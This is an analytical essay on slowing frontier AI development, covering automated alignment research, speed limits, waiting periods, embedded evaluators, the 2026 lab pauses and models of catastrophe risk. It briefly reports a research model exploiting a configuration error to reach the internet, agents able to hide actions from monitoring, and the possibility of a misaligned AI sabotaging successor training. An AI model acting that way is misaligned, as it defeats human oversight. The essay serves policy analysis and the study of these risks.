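In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. It raised that version's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. A feedback loop would need each model to help align a more capable successor. This test is closer to that, although the early version had already had some alignment training.

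All of this worked because a computer could quickly tell whether a method had succeeded. Such a search can't fix a failure that has no test, and some failures may appear only when a system works by itself for days. With five agents training in parallel, 150 half-hour trials take 15 hours, but 150 two-day trials take two months. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

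The amount of safety research AI can do also depends on how much of it companies fund. Anthropic recently used about 6% of its research computing on safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. If AI made every kind of research ten times as productive, safety's share of computing would stay the same unless the company changed it.

### Decisions that people can't hand over

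Many responses end with somebody's agreement, and AI can speed up the preparation much more than the agreement itself:

| Response | What AI could do quickly | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| A new safety law | Draft it and summarise thousands of public comments | Voting for it and answering to the public |
| A treaty | Search for terms that each side might accept | Making a commitment and believing the other side's |
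| An inspection of an AI system | Run tests and read millions of records | An independent reason to trust the result |
| A new vaccine | Design it and plan the trials | Volunteering for the trials and agreeing to the injection |

Chan and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and others in which AI helped groups find common ground on political questions. Participants tended to prefer the AI's summaries of their shared position to those of human mediators. A parliament might reach a compromise sooner with such help. But if people accept a decision partly because they had a say in it, replacing the debate with an AI's prediction of its outcome would remove that reason for accepting it.

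If AI systems do the research, inspection is difficult because the obvious way to check millions of their actions is with more AI systems, which might share the same faults. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and warn that a misaligned system could sabotage the training of its successors. People outside the loop therefore have to check at least some of the work, which they can only do at human speed.

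Chan and colleagues suggest bringing AI into government carefully and keeping emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress. They also want citizens' groups to have timely access to good AI systems, so they can detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI by officials. Otherwise, a faster government might outpace the people meant to hold it to account.

### How a speed limit might work

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The frontier means the most capable systems. The signatories asked for the ability to slow development, but they didn't all want to use it in the same way. Dean Ball, who signed, wrote that he and most of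 the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's (quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

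Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how far capabilities may rise within a given period. The timeline based on their figures, in which AI makes 38 months' worth of software progress in 15 months, shows how tight such a limit would have to be:

| Fastest pace allowed | Months until 38 months' worth of progress | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 15 | none |
| 3 times today's | 18 | 3 |
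| 2 times today's | 22 | 7 |
| 1.5 times today's | 27 | 12 |
| Today's | 38 | 23 |

On this timeline, gaining Amodei's extra year or two requires limiting AI progress to between 1 and 1.5 times today's pace. Ball's looser limit would gain only a few months at first. It would matter more later, when progress without a limit would have far exceeded ten times today's pace.

Governments would also need a way to measure AI progress. The timeline is based on software efficiency, which outsiders can't see. A limit on AI systems' test scores would be easier to enforce, but companies could keep scores low on purpose, and a dangerous skill such as hacking could improve sharply while the average score hardly changed.

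The law Amodei later proposed avoids part of this problem by limiting time instead. It might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days.

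A required wait lengthens each round of improvement. If a round takes 105 days, a 14-day wait adds 13% and a 90-day wait adds 86%. If AI cut the rest of the round to two weeks, the 14-day wait would double its length and the 90-day wait would make it more than seven times as long. The rule would therefore slow progress much less now than it would once rounds had become very short. However, older models could keep doing research during the wait, and companies could try to achieve more in each round, so a wait would work better if combined with some limit on the gains per round.

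### Indicators, prepared plans and inspections

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures and put them into effect as evidence arrives. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Ord wants companies to report generation times, which would belong on the same list.

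As a hypothetical example, a law might bar a company whose algorithms double in efficiency in under three months from expanding its automated research until outsiders have checked its monitoring. The threshold has to be low because, as Li and colleagues calculated, progress may be three times as fast by the time an observer can be confident that it is accelerating. A low threshold also produces more false alarms, so it would make sense for early signs to trigger milder measures, such as extra inspections, and for stronger signs to trigger a halt.

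Someone has to check the reports, and Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Six METR researchers have had access to new Claude models since mid-October 2026, according to Punto Informatico. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but says that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

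Checking on AI research is harder in another country than at home. Countries could verify a limit on computing power more easily than a limit on software research, because a large training run needs a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, while a better algorithm may be a few hundred lines of code and easy to hide. But the main reason for wanting a limit is the fast feedback in software, where better AI speeds up the research that improves it. Chan and colleagues recommend funding research on verification and preparing ways to pause particular research jobs inside data centres. In the meantime, countries could share reports of incidents. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly written law might let a government slow down every company except the one it favours.

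### What the pauses of 2026 stopped

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the models and lasted 11 days, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI tightened security and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws and that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had fixed them.

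So even a short pause can be useful if people know what they want to fix, but it can't show that they found every problem. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

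Anthropic's delay was longer and followed no particular incident. In November Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Customers kept access to existing models.

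Six weeks is about a tenth of the shorter delay Amodei had hoped for in September. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the capabilities index rises by about 1.6 points in that time. The true delay could be even shorter, since a later run can use better algorithms and chips. Moving 100 researchers might slow progress for longer if they don't move back.

Both companies decided for themselves when to stop and restart. The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop training for a few weeks and survive. It is much less clear whether one would wait for a year while a competitor caught up.

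### Rivals and governments

A company can slow down alone only while its lead lasts. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a six-week delay uses up about a third of that lead. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team, wrote that many of his colleagues felt trapped, because less careful firms would take their place if their own firms stopped, but they might help cause enormous harm if they continued. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* quotes Benton and reports that Amodei wants the government to consider letting AI companies agree on safety standards without breaking competition law.

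Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both endorsed Amodei's September essay. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Keeping them from the public would reduce misuse by customers but wouldn't weaken the feedback loop, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

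In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set its own pace, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. A limit on everyone would tend to keep the leader ahead. This is a good reason for someone else to set the limit, but it doesn't show that a limit is a bad idea.

President Donald Trump has so far rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. That reaction isn't surprising, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Chip controls might lengthen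 the American lead and so let American companies wait longer without falling behind, but they also give China less reason to cooperate.

The American and Chinese governments haven't ruled out all cooperation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes an American plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents, and says a White House accord favoured measures similar to embedded evaluators. A law limiting the speed of AI development would be a much larger step. Democrats won control of the new Congress, but Trump could veto such a law.

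Other politicians think a slowdown is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such AI first and because of AI's benefits. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei should say whether he would want a pause if every country took part. If countries can verify that everyone has stopped, fear of rivals is an argument only against stopping alone.

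### The case for speed

Delay can also cause harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would lead to an earlier cure for a common disease, slowing it down means that people die who would have lived. It may also leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that AI could help end.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes dangers that build up for as long as a situation lasts from dangers that come with making a change. A world with nuclear weapons, for example, runs some risk of nuclear war every year. Building the first AI far more capable than people might instead carry a one-time risk, however long the work takes.

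Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.2%, the passage to safe advanced AI takes 100 years, and the transition itself adds a 5% risk. The total risk is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ × 0.95 ≈ 22%

If the passage takes ten years and the transition is no more dangerous, the total is only about 7%. Haste makes the transition riskier, but the ten-year passage is still safer unless the transition risk rises above about 21%. That threshold depends on the yearly risk:

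| Yearly risk | Total risk over 100 years, with a 5% transition risk | Transition risk above which ten years is more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 0.05% | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 0.2% | 22% | 21% |
| 0.5% | 42% | 40% |

The example assumes that advanced AI ends the yearly risk. If nuclear war remained just as likely afterwards, reaching advanced AI early would not reduce the total risk. The example also assumes that each year of the fast passage is as safe as each year of the slow one. If the yearly risk comes mostly from new inventions, and a century's worth of them arrives in a decade, the yearly risk might be 2% instead of 0.2%. The total would then be about 22% again, even with no increase in the transition risk.

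The current proposals would add a year or two, not 90 years. At 0.2% a year, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the transition risk from 5% to below about 4.6%. So someone can believe that a century of delay would be a disaster and still favour a short delay, as long as people use the time well.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let the yearly risk change as the economy grows. In a simplified version of their model, A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible output that people consume after paying for safety:

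consumption = A·x and yearly risk = k·Aᵃ·xᵇ

Better technology raises the risk, and spending more on safety reduces it by lowering x, the share of potential output that people consume. Suppose the risk is proportional to technologyᵃ × xᵇ, with a = 1 and b = 2. If technology doubles and people halve x, they consume as much as before, but the risk halves, because 2 × (½)² = ½. They could consume a little more than before and still be safer.

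As people get richer, they might well choose to give up some consumption for safety, since another car is worth less to someone who already has several, while staying alive is worth more. The yearly risk of catastrophe can then rise at first and later fall, as pollution has done in some countries. Faster growth gets people through this rise and fall in fewer years, so the total risk is lower. Aschenbrenner and Trammell find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

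The result depends on people being able to buy safety and choosing to do so in time. In the model, one planner sets policy for the whole world and adjusts it immediately. Real governments compete with one another and take years to change policy. Suppose x stays the same for the five years it takes to pass a law. If technology improves by 2% a year, the yearly risk rises by about 10% before the law takes effect, but at 20% a year it rises to about two and a half times its starting level.
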